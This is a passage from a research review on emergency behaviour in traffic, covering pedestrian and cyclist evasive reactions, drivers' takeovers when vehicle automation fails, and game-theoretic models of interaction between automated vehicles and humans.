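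Older pedestrians react more slowly than younger ones, and in different ways. In *Observations on Pedestrian Pre-Crash Reactions during Simulated Accidents*, Soni, Robert and colleagues surprised volunteers with a simulated accident in projected traffic. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, the study had 12 participants aged 18 to 30 and 11 aged 60 to 75, with 51 trials in all. The younger group took 0.50 s to react on average and the older group 0.72 s. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3 m in the extra 0.22 s. The younger group sped up in 60% of its reactions. The older group froze (38%) about as often as it ran (40%), and those who froze raised their arms to cover their face and head.

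Reactions also affect the injuries if a collision happens. The same project simulated a 40 km/h collision with a person in each of the 51 recorded postures. A standard measure of head injury was lower in 46 of them than in an ordinary walking posture, and higher in 5.

### What crash footage adds

Video of real crashes removes the doubt about whether people felt endangered. In *Applying AI Methods on Video Documented Car-VRU Front Crashes*, Lich, Mönnich and colleagues examined recordings from Korean taxis that had hit 319 pedestrians and 50 cyclists. The pedestrian noticed the taxi beforehand in 48% of the pedestrian crashes and did not in 43%. The table compares the reactions of the pedestrians who noticed with the reactions of people in the experiments.

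| Reaction | Tsinghua, noticed the car | Projected traffic, aged 18–30 | Projected traffic, aged 60–75 | Taxi crashes, noticed the taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, froze or stepped back | 54% | 40% | 60% | 31% (stopped or slowed) |
| Sped up | 38% | 60% | 40% | 16% |
| Other movement or defensive posture | 8% | – | – | 13% |
| No change | – | – | – | 38% |

The largest difference is in the last row. More than a third of the pedestrians who saw the taxi carried on as before, but nobody in the experiments did. Part of this difference is due to definitions, since Nie and colleagues' category for no reaction includes only people who had not noticed the car. Real pedestrians may also see a car and expect its driver to stop, but people are less likely to expect this of a car that runs a red light at 80 km/h.

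Crash footage, like the crash files on drivers' swerves, leaves out everyone who avoided a collision. In the Tsinghua experiment, the pedestrian had not reacted in 15 of the 22 virtual collisions (68%), compared with 40% of all 40 cases. Pedestrians stepped back in 33% of all cases but only about 9% of the collisions, because stepping back usually prevented one. A model trained only on crash footage would therefore overestimate how often people walk on and underestimate how often they step back.

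Other collections of footage show more evasive action. Han, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Vulnerable Road User Kinematics Before/During/After Vehicle Collisions*, found avoidance motions in 66% of 200 pedestrian crashes. Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano, in *Characterising vulnerable road user evasive manoeuvring in real-world crashes*, reviewed 522 dashcam collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users. They judged that 63% of these road users saw the collision coming and that about 87% of those, or 55% of the total, tried to avoid it. The corresponding share of Lich and colleagues' pedestrians is about 29%.

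The recordings may explain some of the gap. The taxi cameras took five low-resolution pictures a second, so they could miss a flinch between frames. Han and colleagues counted raised hands as avoidance. Campolettano and colleagues also used vehicle sensors and did not rely on police or injury reports, which miss contacts that a last-moment movement made harmless. In all three studies, a person watching the video had to judge whether the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle.

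Time was often too short for any reaction to help. In a quarter of the taxi crashes with pedestrians, the time to collision (TTC) was below 1.2 s. A pedestrian who took 0.8 s to start moving, as participants in the Tsinghua study did, would have had less than 0.4 s left. Even the Tsinghua participants who were hit after noticing the car had 0.76 s on average, and those who escaped had more than 1.5 s.

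### Cyclists

There is much less evidence on cyclists. Of the 50 in the taxi footage, 26 saw the car, and 20 of these showed no reaction. Two sped up, two steered away and two combined movements. So the shares that Lich and colleagues report for cyclists' evasive actions are based on six people. None of the six is recorded as only braking, but braking hardly changes a rider's posture and could easily be missed in coarse video. Han and colleagues saw avoidance motions in 53.5% of 200 crashes with riders of two-wheelers.

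A bicycle's speed limits what its rider can do. A pedestrian walking at 1 m/s and slowing at the Tsinghua rate stops within about 0.2 m. A cyclist who brakes from 18 km/h at, say, 4 m/s² needs 3.1 m and 1.25 s to stop, and cannot step backwards. This makes a cyclist's path easier to predict for the first half second. After that, the path depends on whether the rider brakes, swerves or pedals harder to get across, and too few cases have been recorded to estimate reliably how likely each response is.

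More footage of near-crashes would help, particularly from intersections. In a Nagoya University dissertation that uses drive-recorder video, Zhao notes that 53.4% of cyclists' accidents in Japan happen at intersections.

### Learning evasive behaviour from near-misses

Near-miss video includes people who avoided a collision, and researchers at the University of British Columbia and elsewhere have used it to model evasive behaviour. Their main method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that maximises a given reward.

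In a common version, each possible path has features f, such as distance from the car, walking speed and sharpness of turning. The model assigns the path a probability

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ wₖ fₖ),

and adjusts the weights w until the recorded paths become as likely as possible. If the weighted sum for stepping back is higher than for walking on by 2, the model considers stepping back e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Once it has the weights, it can simulate people in near-misses that nobody recorded.

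Nasernejad, in *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to pedestrians and vehicles so that engineers could test the safety of a road design in simulation before building it. *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* uses trajectories recorded in Shanghai to learn one reward function for the motorcyclist and another for the pedestrian. A second network classifies paths as simulated or real, and training adjusts the reward functions until the network can no longer distinguish them. This multi-agent model predicted paths and evasive actions better than a single-agent model, which learned a flexible reward function for one road user.

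That ranking supports modelling both parties together, but comparing two models doesn't show how often the predicted action is right, which is information a planner needs. The method also assumes that road users act rationally to maximise their reward. A pedestrian who steps back because it is the shortest way out fits this assumption, but one who freezes with their arms over their face probably doesn't. If freezing is common in the data, the model can still give it a high reward and predict it in similar situations. However, it would not capture the fright that causes the freezing, so its predictions could be wrong where the fright is stronger or weaker.

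Near-miss data have their own selection problem, because they exclude people who were hit. Both startled participants in the Tsinghua experiment would be missing from such a data set. A model of the whole range of behaviour needs data on both crashes and near-misses, in the proportions in which they occur.

How analysts label the video also matters. PedAnalyze's *Pedestrian Behavior Tags*, a scheme for annotating pedestrian video, has separate labels for jumping out of the vehicle's lane and jumping into it. In the experiments above, both count as "speeding up" or "running" if the person moves forwards, although they have opposite consequences for the vehicle.

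Studies of everyday encounters use the same method with far more data. Noonan, Gershon and colleagues estimated what drivers and pedestrians value in real encounters, examined the role of pedestrians' pauses, and compared marked crossings with places where people cross without markings. These estimates may help predict who goes first, but it is unclear whether they still apply once someone is frightened.

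### Why pedestrians are harder to predict than drivers

Pedestrians are harder to predict than cars because they can change speed within a step and no lane markings suggest which way they will go. The Tsinghua participants who ran reached their new speed in 0.12 s. Drivers usually stay in a lane, and a moving car cannot reverse direction. Pedestrians' range of movement is not unusually large, though. A car swerving at 6 m/s² shifts 3 m sideways in a second, more than the 2 m spread between a pedestrian who runs and one who steps back.

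The most useful thing to know is whether the pedestrian has seen the vehicle. In the Tsinghua experiment, 17 of the 24 pedestrians who noticed the car escaped, compared with one of the 16 who did not notice it. A camera can pick up hints of this from head direction and posture, which may change before speed does. In *Virtual Reality-Simulated Interaction Between Micro-Mobility Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2026), people bent their knees less and kept each foot on the ground for a shorter time during stressful encounters with a virtual e-scooter. Their walking speed did not change significantly, so a system that tracked only speed would have missed the reaction.

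But posture is difficult to read from a moving car. Even after enhancing their taxi videos with AI, Lich and colleagues obtained plausible body shapes and movements for only 37 of the 319 pedestrians. The taxi cameras date from around 2010, and those on today's automated vehicles are much better, but distance, darkness and other people still obscure the knees and eyes.

Sometimes the person is completely hidden. Campolettano and colleagues found that something blocked the view in about a quarter of the collisions they studied. An obstruction usually hides the car from the pedestrian too, so the pedestrian is also unprepared. When stopped vehicles blocked the view, 12 of the 22 Tsinghua participants failed to notice the car, compared with 4 of 18 when the view was clear.

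A pedestrian's response also depends on their condition, much of which an observer can't see. Bontje and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which mental load weakened people's response to the evidence for crossing, a finding supported by recordings of brain activity. Someone absorbed in a phone call may therefore react less to a car they can see. Little is known about how drunk or disabled pedestrians respond in emergencies, because experimenters tend to exclude them. Nie and colleagues, for example, admitted only people with normal vision, hearing and gait.

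### What virtual reality cannot settle

*Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023) explains that researchers often validate a virtual environment by comparing behaviour in it with behaviour in the real one. This is easy for ordinary walking, but it would be unethical to expose people to a real imminent collision. Crash footage is a poor substitute because it leaves out people who avoided being hit.

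Li and colleagues cite muscle activity well above that of normal walking as a sign that their scenarios worked. This is good evidence that participants were startled, but weaker evidence that they would respond the same way on a real street, where a fall could injure them and they wouldn't risk tripping because of a headset. The reaction times probably generalize better than the share of participants who chose each response. In both sets of experiments, participants started moving roughly 0.5 to 0.8 s after the danger appeared, even though the equipment and countries differed, while the share who ran ranged from 38% to 60%.

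### Children

None of these emergency experiments included anyone under 18, so there are no comparable reaction times or shares for children. This is a serious gap because an ordinary parked car can hide a child, and children often run into the road, as the child in the Santa Monica collision did.

Adult reaction times and decelerations give a rough estimate of how far a running child travels before stopping. An adult walking at 1 m/s who reacts in 0.5 s and slows at 2.4 m/s² stops after 0.7 m. A child running at 3 m/s, with the same reaction time and deceleration, needs 3.4 m, about the width of a lane. A child who first sees the car when emerging from between parked vehicles would still be moving forwards when it arrives, even if they try to stop at once. A vehicle can reasonably predict that a running child will keep going for the first second or so. Predicting further ahead would require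 knowing whether children freeze, turn back or run faster when frightened, and at what age they begin to react like adults.

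## How does the person inside respond when automation fails?

The level of automation determines whether the person in the driving seat must ever step in. On the scale set by SAE International, an engineering body, Level 1 and 2 systems control speed, steering or both while the driver keeps watching the road. These systems assist the driver and are not automated driving systems (ADS). At Level 3, an ADS drives and the person may look away, but must take over when the system reaches a limit. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over.

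A takeover request is a sound, light or vibration that tells the person to resume control. The system can issue one only if it detects that it is reaching a limit. In a silent failure, the system makes an error without warning. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, attribute these failures to malfunctions, limits that the system cannot detect, and objects that it misclassifies or misses. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning.

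### Taking over and avoiding the crash

Researchers often judge a takeover by how quickly the driver switches the automation off. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this predicts how well the driver avoids a collision. In a moving simulator, 75 drivers let the car drive itself at 70 mph on a motorway. For 100 seconds before each event, the researchers limited what four of the five groups could see or gave them a task. The view then returned, and a flashing symbol invited the driver to check the road and intervene if necessary. Three seconds later, in two of the six events, the car ahead braked at 5 m/s².

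| Before the alert | Average takeover time | Average start of avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s |
| Clear view and a spoken memory task | 4.11 s | 4.93 s |
| Light fog | 4.13 s | 4.68 s |
| Road hidden, with quiz questions | 4.39 s | 4.96 s |
| Road hidden | 4.53 s | 5.10 s |

Takeover time and the time to begin avoiding the car ahead are both measured from the moment the view returned. Drivers who had seen less took over later, but the groups did not differ reliably in when they began to avoid the car. A long takeover time did not predict a collision either. In all 16 collisions among the 124 cases analysed, the driver began to brake or steer only after 1/TTC had passed about 0.3 s⁻¹ (a TTC of 3.3 s). The drivers who crashed had only braked, while some who started equally late avoided a collision by steering.

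The experiment's design explains part of this independence. There was nothing to avoid for the first 3 s, so drivers who took over early gained little. If an obstacle is already close when the request sounds, a slow takeover will also delay avoidance, because any real braking or steering ends the automation. The 124 cases exclude 11 in which the driver skidded while braking and steering, and one in which the driver never responded.

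### When cruise control silently fails to brake

*How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, by Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which drivers got no alert, unlike those in Louw and colleagues' study. In a moving-base simulator in Gothenburg, 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h. They first used ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and leaves the braking to the driver, and then adaptive cruise control (ACC), which also brakes to keep a time gap, here 2.5 s. The van braked six times in each drive, and the ACC failed to respond to the third and sixth. A barrier stopped drivers from steering round the van.

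Drivers braked later when the ACC failed than they did with ordinary cruise control. With both systems, they braked sooner when the van braked harder. They also responded faster to the second ACC failure than to the first. When asked afterwards what had first alarmed them, 27 participants said the ACC had not done what they expected, and 12 mentioned the shrinking distance. Nine had not noticed any failure.

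In Svärd and colleagues' evidence accumulation model, the driver brakes once enough unexpected looming has built up. To explain the delay, the researchers changed this model in two ways.

- The looming prediction model changes the expectation. The driver expects the looming that a working ACC would allow, and accumulates only the excess. All parameters keep their manual values.
- The lower gain model changes the driver's alertness. Supervising is dull, so the same looming adds evidence more slowly.

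Fitted to the cruise-control data, the gain K was 4.8 and M, the sum of other evidence, was 0.025. The lower gain model needed a K of 1.6 to match the ACC failures. The effect of this change is easiest to see in terms of the gap. For a driver who expects no looming, the error is 1/TTC, the rate at which the gap s shrinks divided by the gap itself. Added up from an initial gap s₀, this comes to ln(s₀/s). Starting from zero evidence and without noise, the simulated driver therefore brakes when

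K ln(s₀/s) − Mt = 1.

This happens when the gap has shrunk by about a fifth if K is 4.8, or by half if K is 1.6.

Both models reproduced the average response times. The lower gain model fitted better overall, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameter, because it came closer to the wide spread of responses. The looming prediction model, however, predicted the averages for ACC failures without refitting. It might also have produced more spread if the researchers had not given every simulated driver a perfect understanding of the ACC.

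The two models should differ in how the delay depends on urgency. With its fitted values, the lower gain model delays braking by 1.8 s when the van brakes at 3 m/s² and by 1.5 s at 4 m/s², while the looming prediction model implies a more constant delay. The experiment showed no reliable change in the delay, but it had only about 16 people at each braking level and could easily have missed a 0.3 s difference. The researchers did not measure alertness, and a 25-minute drive may be too short to reduce it. Both explanations could also be true.

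### Is a delayed manual driver enough?

A model of the fallback driver could be a model of manual driving with a delay added. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) concluded from 83 articles on takeovers that the modeled driver should make much the same decisions as a manual driver in an emergency, but later. The modeled driver should also respond more slowly when there is more time, and more slowly still when holding something. A phone in the hand delays the takeover more than the same task on a mounted screen, so freeing the hands takes additional time.

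Researchers tested 64 drivers in a simulated platoon of three vehicles at 65 mph, with a 1 s gap and Level 2 automation. Only half of the drivers got a takeover request. The lead vehicle either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Urgency clearly affected takeover times. The median time was longer without a request in every scenario, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The participants had been told to keep their hands on the wheel and concentrate on the road, which the researchers call a best case for silent failures.

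The same accumulation model fitted these drivers' braking times better than a plain statistical distribution, but with very different parameter values. The gain K was 7.7, almost five times the value for the Gothenburg ACC failures, and M was −0.3. A negative M counts as evidence for braking, so without noise this simulated driver would brake after 3.3 s even if nothing loomed. Brake lights, the request or the instructions may explain this. The difference in K means that a gain measured after one period of automation can't be assumed to apply after another.

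The way drivers brake or steer once they have started seems to change less. Louw and colleagues found that drivers pressed the pedal or turned the wheel faster in more urgent situations, as manual drivers do, however little they had seen beforehand. McDonald and colleagues reproduced avoidance steering with a single pulse whose size depends on looming, followed by continuous corrections to settle the car in its lane. The pulse explained 77% of the variation in steering during avoidance, but the corrections explained only 32% of the variation afterwards.

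It is less clear how automation affects the choice of manoeuvre. In Louw and colleagues' 124 cases, drivers mainly steered in 68, braked and then steered in 20, and mainly braked in 36. Most manual drivers in the SHRP2 rear-end events only braked. Automation may make steering more likely, but so may the scenario Louw and colleagues used, in which a car braked hard on a three-lane motorway. The two effects cannot be separated in their study.

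An average delay also doesn't show how late the slowest drivers respond. Mole and colleagues made the automated steering drift by different amounts on a simulated bend, sometimes while the driver listened for target letters. Response times depended on how quickly the car was leaving the lane and on the listening task, and they varied more when the car drifted slowly. Their model includes variation both between drivers and within each driver's responses, and it predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. However, drivers took over by pulling a paddle, so the experiment measured how soon they noticed the drift rather than how soon they steered.

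Active inference, the theory behind Schumann and colleagues' collision-avoidance model, can represent why drivers differ. Wei, McDonald, Garcia and Alambeigi applied it to automation failures in 2022. According to Safe-D's *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models*, researchers could inspect the probabilities the model had learned and correct errors caused by limited training data. A later paper, *Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers*, fitted such a model to takeovers in a simulator and compared its parameters with drivers' questionnaire answers about themselves. More fatigued drivers had parameters that made them less certain whether they needed to take over. Drivers with better situation awareness had a more precise picture of their surroundings. These are correlations, so they do not show that making a driver less tired would change the parameters.

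### Takeovers on real roads

The largest recent evidence from production cars comes from Level 2 systems. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. Factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of them, and openpilot, an add-on system, in the rest. The researchers excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206.

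When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often grew after disengagement. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 s after disengagement.

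This does not mean that taking over made matters worse. With a gap s and closing speed c, TTC keeps falling until the following car's deceleration exceeds that of the car ahead by more than c²/s. For a car closing at 10 m/s with 25 m left, that difference is 4 m/s², which takes a driver time to reach. TTC also keeps falling at first when a manual driver brakes late.

The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 97 of those the recorded signals did not show that vehicle, showed it late or disagreed with the video. These 97 look like silent failures, although the recordings do not show what the factory system itself detected.

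All these drivers took over, so the data cannot show how often people miss a failure. They were also supposed to be watching the road, whereas a person using a production eyes-off system may be reading when the request to take over comes. No comparable data set seems to be public for those systems, and the evidence on them still comes mainly from simulators.

### How early must the car warn or brake?

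In the Gothenburg scenario, with the van braking at 3.5 m/s², a warning has little time to work. The timeline uses the fitted braking times without noise. Deceleration follows the average profile that McDonald and colleagues fitted to their urgent scenario, building up to 7.4 m/s² over 1.6 s.

| Time | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The van starts to brake and the ACC does not respond | 69 m |
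| 2.8 s | A driver using ordinary cruise control would brake, and stop in time | 56 m |
| 3.8 s | Last chance to start braking with the gradual build-up | 44 m |
| 4.3 s | A collision alarm set to 2 s before contact sounds | 37 m |
| 4.5 s | The driver supervising the ACC starts to brake (lower gain model) | 35 m |
| 4.7 s | Last chance if the car brakes at 8 m/s² at once | 30 m |
| 6.7 s | The car hits the van at a closing speed of 46 km/h | 0 m |

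The alarm, set as in Louw and colleagues' simulator, comes too late here for a driver who brakes gradually. A driver who needs 2 s to respond would have to get the warning by 1.8 s, when the time to collision is still 10 s, and warnings that early would often be false. For a driver who needs 4 s, no warning triggered by the van's braking could come soon enough, so the car has to brake by itself. An independent emergency-braking system could start braking as late as 4.7 s.

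The supervising driver can still avoid the crash. Braking immediately at 8 m/s² stops the car with almost 8 m to spare, but braking equally hard half a second later would not prevent the crash.

A planned takeover request can come much earlier. Stopping from 100 km/h with the same build-up of braking takes 73 m, so a driver who needs 5 s to start braking must be warned when a stationary obstacle is still 7.6 s away at that speed. In one simulator study of takeovers without urgency, the slowest driver took 25.7 s, which would require a warning almost 800 m ahead. An urgent request would need less distance than that, because people respond faster when they have less time.

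A car could also adjust its help to the person who is taking over. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a driver who misjudges distances, dislikes looming objects and acts after a delay. The model re-estimates the size of each effect from the real driver's movements and predicts the next few seconds. With data from 41 people aged 20 to 35, it flagged more hazardous takeovers, and flagged them earlier, than a version with fixed values. Because the model learns from what the driver does after taking over, it cannot help with a driver who has not yet reacted.

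For silent failures, the driver needs some sign that the system has missed something. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested three displays on a simulated windscreen with 48 drivers. One drew boxes around the objects that the system had detected, another showed its planned path, and a third showed both. Drivers could recognise a failure when a pedestrian had no box or the planned path ran through a pedestrian. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, which in turn seemed to improve their takeovers, while the planned path increased their trust most. More trust may not be a benefit when the system is about to hit someone, and a missing box helps only a driver who is already looking at the pedestrian.

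## What happens when vehicle and human react to each other?

In most of the emergency experiments and simulations described so far, including Schumann and colleagues' tests, only one party could react. On a real road, the other driver may also brake or swerve, so each party's best move depends on what the other is about to do.

### Dodging to the same side

Suppose an automated vehicle and a human driver meet head-on in the middle of a road, with only enough time to swerve. If both steer to their own right or both to their own left, they pass each other. If one steers left and the other right, they end up on the same side of the road and collide. The table gives each party 1 for a miss and 0 for a collision, with the automated vehicle's payoff first.

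| | Human steers left | Human steers right |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle steers left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Vehicle steers right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Both left" and "both right" are Nash equilibria: neither party could do better by changing only its own choice. Nothing in the table favours one over the other. If the vehicle estimates that the human will steer right with probability q, it should steer right when q is above one half. But q depends on what the human thinks the vehicle will do. If both choose a side at random, they collide half the time.

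A convention on which way to steer would help prevent head-on collisions. If a share p of drivers steers right to avoid an oncoming vehicle, two drivers collide with probability 2p(1 − p), and an automated vehicle that always steers right collides with a driver with probability 1 − p. These probabilities are 18% and 10% if p is 0.9, and both are 50% if p is 0.5.

Hancock and de Ridder (2003), in *Behavioral Accident Avoidance Science*, studied this situation with 16 pairs of drivers in linked simulators. The two drivers in each pair approached each other head-on, each driving at about 45 mph in the middle lane of what they thought was a one-way road. A hill hid the cars from each other until they were 56 m apart, and the drivers had 1.2 s to react on average. About 72% of the drivers did not brake. They swerved left and right about equally often, and 8 of the pairs collided.

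Guessing would produce the same result, but with only 16 pairs the true collision rate could easily be a third or two-thirds. Some pairs may also have collided because they swerved too late. Reaction times within pairs were closely correlated, which Hancock and de Ridder take as a sign that the drivers' behaviour was linked. However, the drivers in each pair came into view of each other at the same moment and had the same short time to act, which alone could produce the correlation.

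More time does not necessarily solve the problem. In another trial, the drivers could see each other for several seconds because their speeds differed. One of them reported steering right, then left when the other car seemed to follow. Hancock and de Ridder suggest that such collisions happen when each driver's correction falls within the other's response time. If both drivers steer to the same side, notice this 0.8 s later and switch, they are on a collision course again.

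### The freezing robot problem

A planner can avoid this circularity by predicting everyone else's path first and then treating them as moving obstacles. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes how this leads to the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

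One cause of freezing is uncertainty about where nearby people will move, because their predicted positions spread until they block every path. Better predictions of each person would reduce the spread, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument that even perfect predictions would not prevent freezing, since the planner would still not account for people's willingness to make room.

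For example, an automated car needs a 4 s gap to join a line of cars passing at 10 m/s, 2 s apart. If it correctly predicts how the line will move when undisturbed, it will wait until the line ends. A human driver would edge forward. If one driver in the line responds by slowing to 8 m/s for 10 s, that driver falls back 20 m, which opens the gap and delays them by 2 s. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore predict the movements of the robot and the people jointly, treating collision avoidance as cooperative.

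In a near-crash, a planner that finds no safe path may brake hard. This is often the right response, but it can create a second conflict with the driver behind.

### Counting on the human's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, took the opposite approach. Their planner treats the human's reaction as something the car can bring about. It chooses its own actions u_R to maximise

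R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)),

where u_H*(u_R) is the human's best reply, the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

Here x is the current state of both cars, and R_R and R_H are the rewards of the automated car and the human. The researchers learned R_H by inverse reinforcement learning. For each plan, the planner computes the human's best response under R_H and scores the plan on the assumption that the human will respond that way.

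Sadigh and colleagues describe a new planner that merges in front of a human driver, anticipating that the human will brake, whereas a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind them. At a junction, the new planner may back up slightly so that the other driver goes first. The optimisation produces these signals without anyone programming them.

The danger is that the human may not react. Suppose an automated car saves 3 s by merging in front of a human driver, and its designer counts a collision as equivalent to 10,000 s of delay. If the driver will hit the car unless they brake, merging is worthwhile only if the chance that they fail to brake is below about 1 in 3,300. A planner that assumes the human makes the best reply sets this chance at zero. Many drivers in the SHRP2 rear-end emergencies were looking away from the road, so the real chance can be far higher.

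In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later paper by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), the car first tests the driver. For instance, it inches into a junction and uses the driver's response to estimate their attention or driving style. This addresses the problem when there is time for a test, but a car 1.5 s from a collision has to act before it can learn much from one.

The learned reward can also be wrong. Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, compared a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning, the kind these planners use, with recordings from a German motorway and found that the model generalised poorly to real driving.

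Tests with people have been small. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports that the original user study had eight participants, who saw the road from above. Its systematic analysis covered only coarse outcomes, such as whether the human yielded. Sadigh and colleagues concluded that the car could cause the reactions it planned for.

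Scarì and colleagues tested an adapted version of the planner with 20 drivers in linked virtual-reality simulators. Participants either merged onto a motorway or drove along it as another car merged. They believed that another participant was always driving the other car, but the planner drove it in half of each participant's trials. Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% with a human driver, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants spent more time looking at the automated car and felt safe less often. One wrote that the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

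This is some evidence against relying on a predicted best reply, but the result may be partly due to how the researchers adapted the planner. They had to change its model of the car's motion and retune its reward weights for the new scenario. Two of the three researchers also work on a competing approach.

### Planning as a game

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), including Sadigh, object that the 2016 planner treats the human as a pure follower who knows the car's whole future path, accepts it as fixed and never tries to influence it. They argue that this can make the car too aggressive.

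They replace the single reply with a dynamic game, in which both parties can respond to each other repeatedly. A strategic planner looks 5 s ahead in steps of 0.5 s, using a simplified description of how the cars move. At each step, the automated car chooses an action and the human responds to that action only. The human's response is a matter of probability:

P(a_H) ∝ exp(Q_H(a_H)),

where Q_H is the total reward the human can expect after action a_H. If braking is worth 1 more than keeping speed, and these are the only options, the model human brakes 73% of the time. The remaining 27% makes the planner allow for a driver who doesn't yield.

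The planner calculates backwards from the end of the 5 s to find the value of each situation. A second planner uses a detailed model of the car to plan the next half second, and uses these values to evaluate the situation its path leads to. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the automated car first closes in behind the slower human-driven car to press it to change lanes. If that car stays in its lane, the automated car changes lanes and passes.

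The car still moves first at every step, so the human remains a follower, but each step lasts only half a second. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of road users. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by including only some of the surrounding road users as players. In simulated junctions, this avoided some of the unnecessary waiting caused by treating each pair separately. Such simulations cannot show whether real people would behave as modelled.

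Siebinga's more fundamental criticism is that game theory assumes people are rational, maximise their utility and do not communicate. Fisac and colleagues' model partly addresses this, because the human in it can make mistakes and respond repeatedly. But that human still re-evaluates every option at each step, and Siebinga cites evidence that drivers don't do this.

### Merging by communication

In Siebinga's alternative model, drivers keep a plan until it seems too risky. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) sets out the framework, and *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) applies it to two merging drivers. Each modelled driver has a definite plan and communicates it through the car's position, speed and acceleration. The other driver observes this motion and forms a belief, which is a set of probabilities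 for where the car will be at several future moments.

Perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap. A driver makes a new plan when this risk exceeds their personal threshold, and returns to normal driving once it has stayed below a lower threshold for some time. The thresholds also depend on the situation, so a driver who is behind has more reason to act.

Steady driving lowers the risk because it makes a car easier to predict. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long, are expected to be 8 m apart at the merge point, measured from front to front. If one driver's estimate of this distance has a standard deviation of 2 m, the chance of overlap is about 4%. If the other driver's speeding up and slowing down raises the standard deviation to 4 m, the chance is 19%.

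Nine pairs of drivers in linked simulators provided the human data. Each driver had a top-down view of two roads joining at a single point and controlled only their own car's speed. The cars approached at about 10 m/s and would collide if neither driver acted. The drivers gained control 50 m, or about 5 s, before the merge point. Each pair did this 110 times, for a total of 990 trials. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) analyses their pedal use and finds that they tended to hold one acceleration for a while and then switch to another. A model with occasional replanning would predict this pattern.

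The model reproduced the main patterns in the human data. It matched which driver in a pair usually gave way, and its average gap at the merge point was 4.8 m, compared with 4.5 m for people. There were 29 collisions in the simulations and 28 among the human pairs. However, Siebinga and colleagues fitted each driver's thresholds to the same data and chose ten other parameters by hand.

The model also failed in some simulated trials. The left driver accelerated and then changed to braking, but by then the right driver had begun to brake too, so the left car had to stop completely. This is the same problem as dodging to the same side, but with speed instead of steering. Human drivers also miscommunicated, but they either collided or recovered with a smaller change of speed, and never stopped completely.

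### A driver and a pedestrian reading each other

The 2023 model by Markkula and colleagues, which explained why pedestrians hesitate at the kerb, adds reasoning about what the other person wants. The modelled driver or pedestrian calculates the value of each possible action a as

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) V(a | b),

where b is something the other person might do, such as going first. P(b | a) is the probability that they do it if the first person chooses a. The model estimates this from how the other person is moving and from what would be worthwhile for them. Noisy evidence about these values builds up until one action is clearly better than the current one.

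The probability of a reaction, P(b | a), depends on the action a, so an action can be worthwhile because of the reaction it produces. Drivers who yield to a pedestrian often brake harder than necessary and stop short of the crossing. Suppose the pedestrian has a 50% chance of going promptly if the driver brakes gently and an 80% chance if the driver brakes hard. If the driver values a prompt crossing at 1 and subtracts 0.1 for the extra braking, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for hard braking and 0.5 for gentle braking.

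Markkula and colleagues set out to explain five known behaviours, including stopping short and drivers speeding up to discourage a pedestrian from crossing. Versions of their model could reproduce stopping short if the simulated road users valued the longer-term future, but not if they valued only the next half second, even when they also reasoned about the other person. Only a model that combined all the mechanisms produced all five behaviours, although its drivers sped up less than real ones do.

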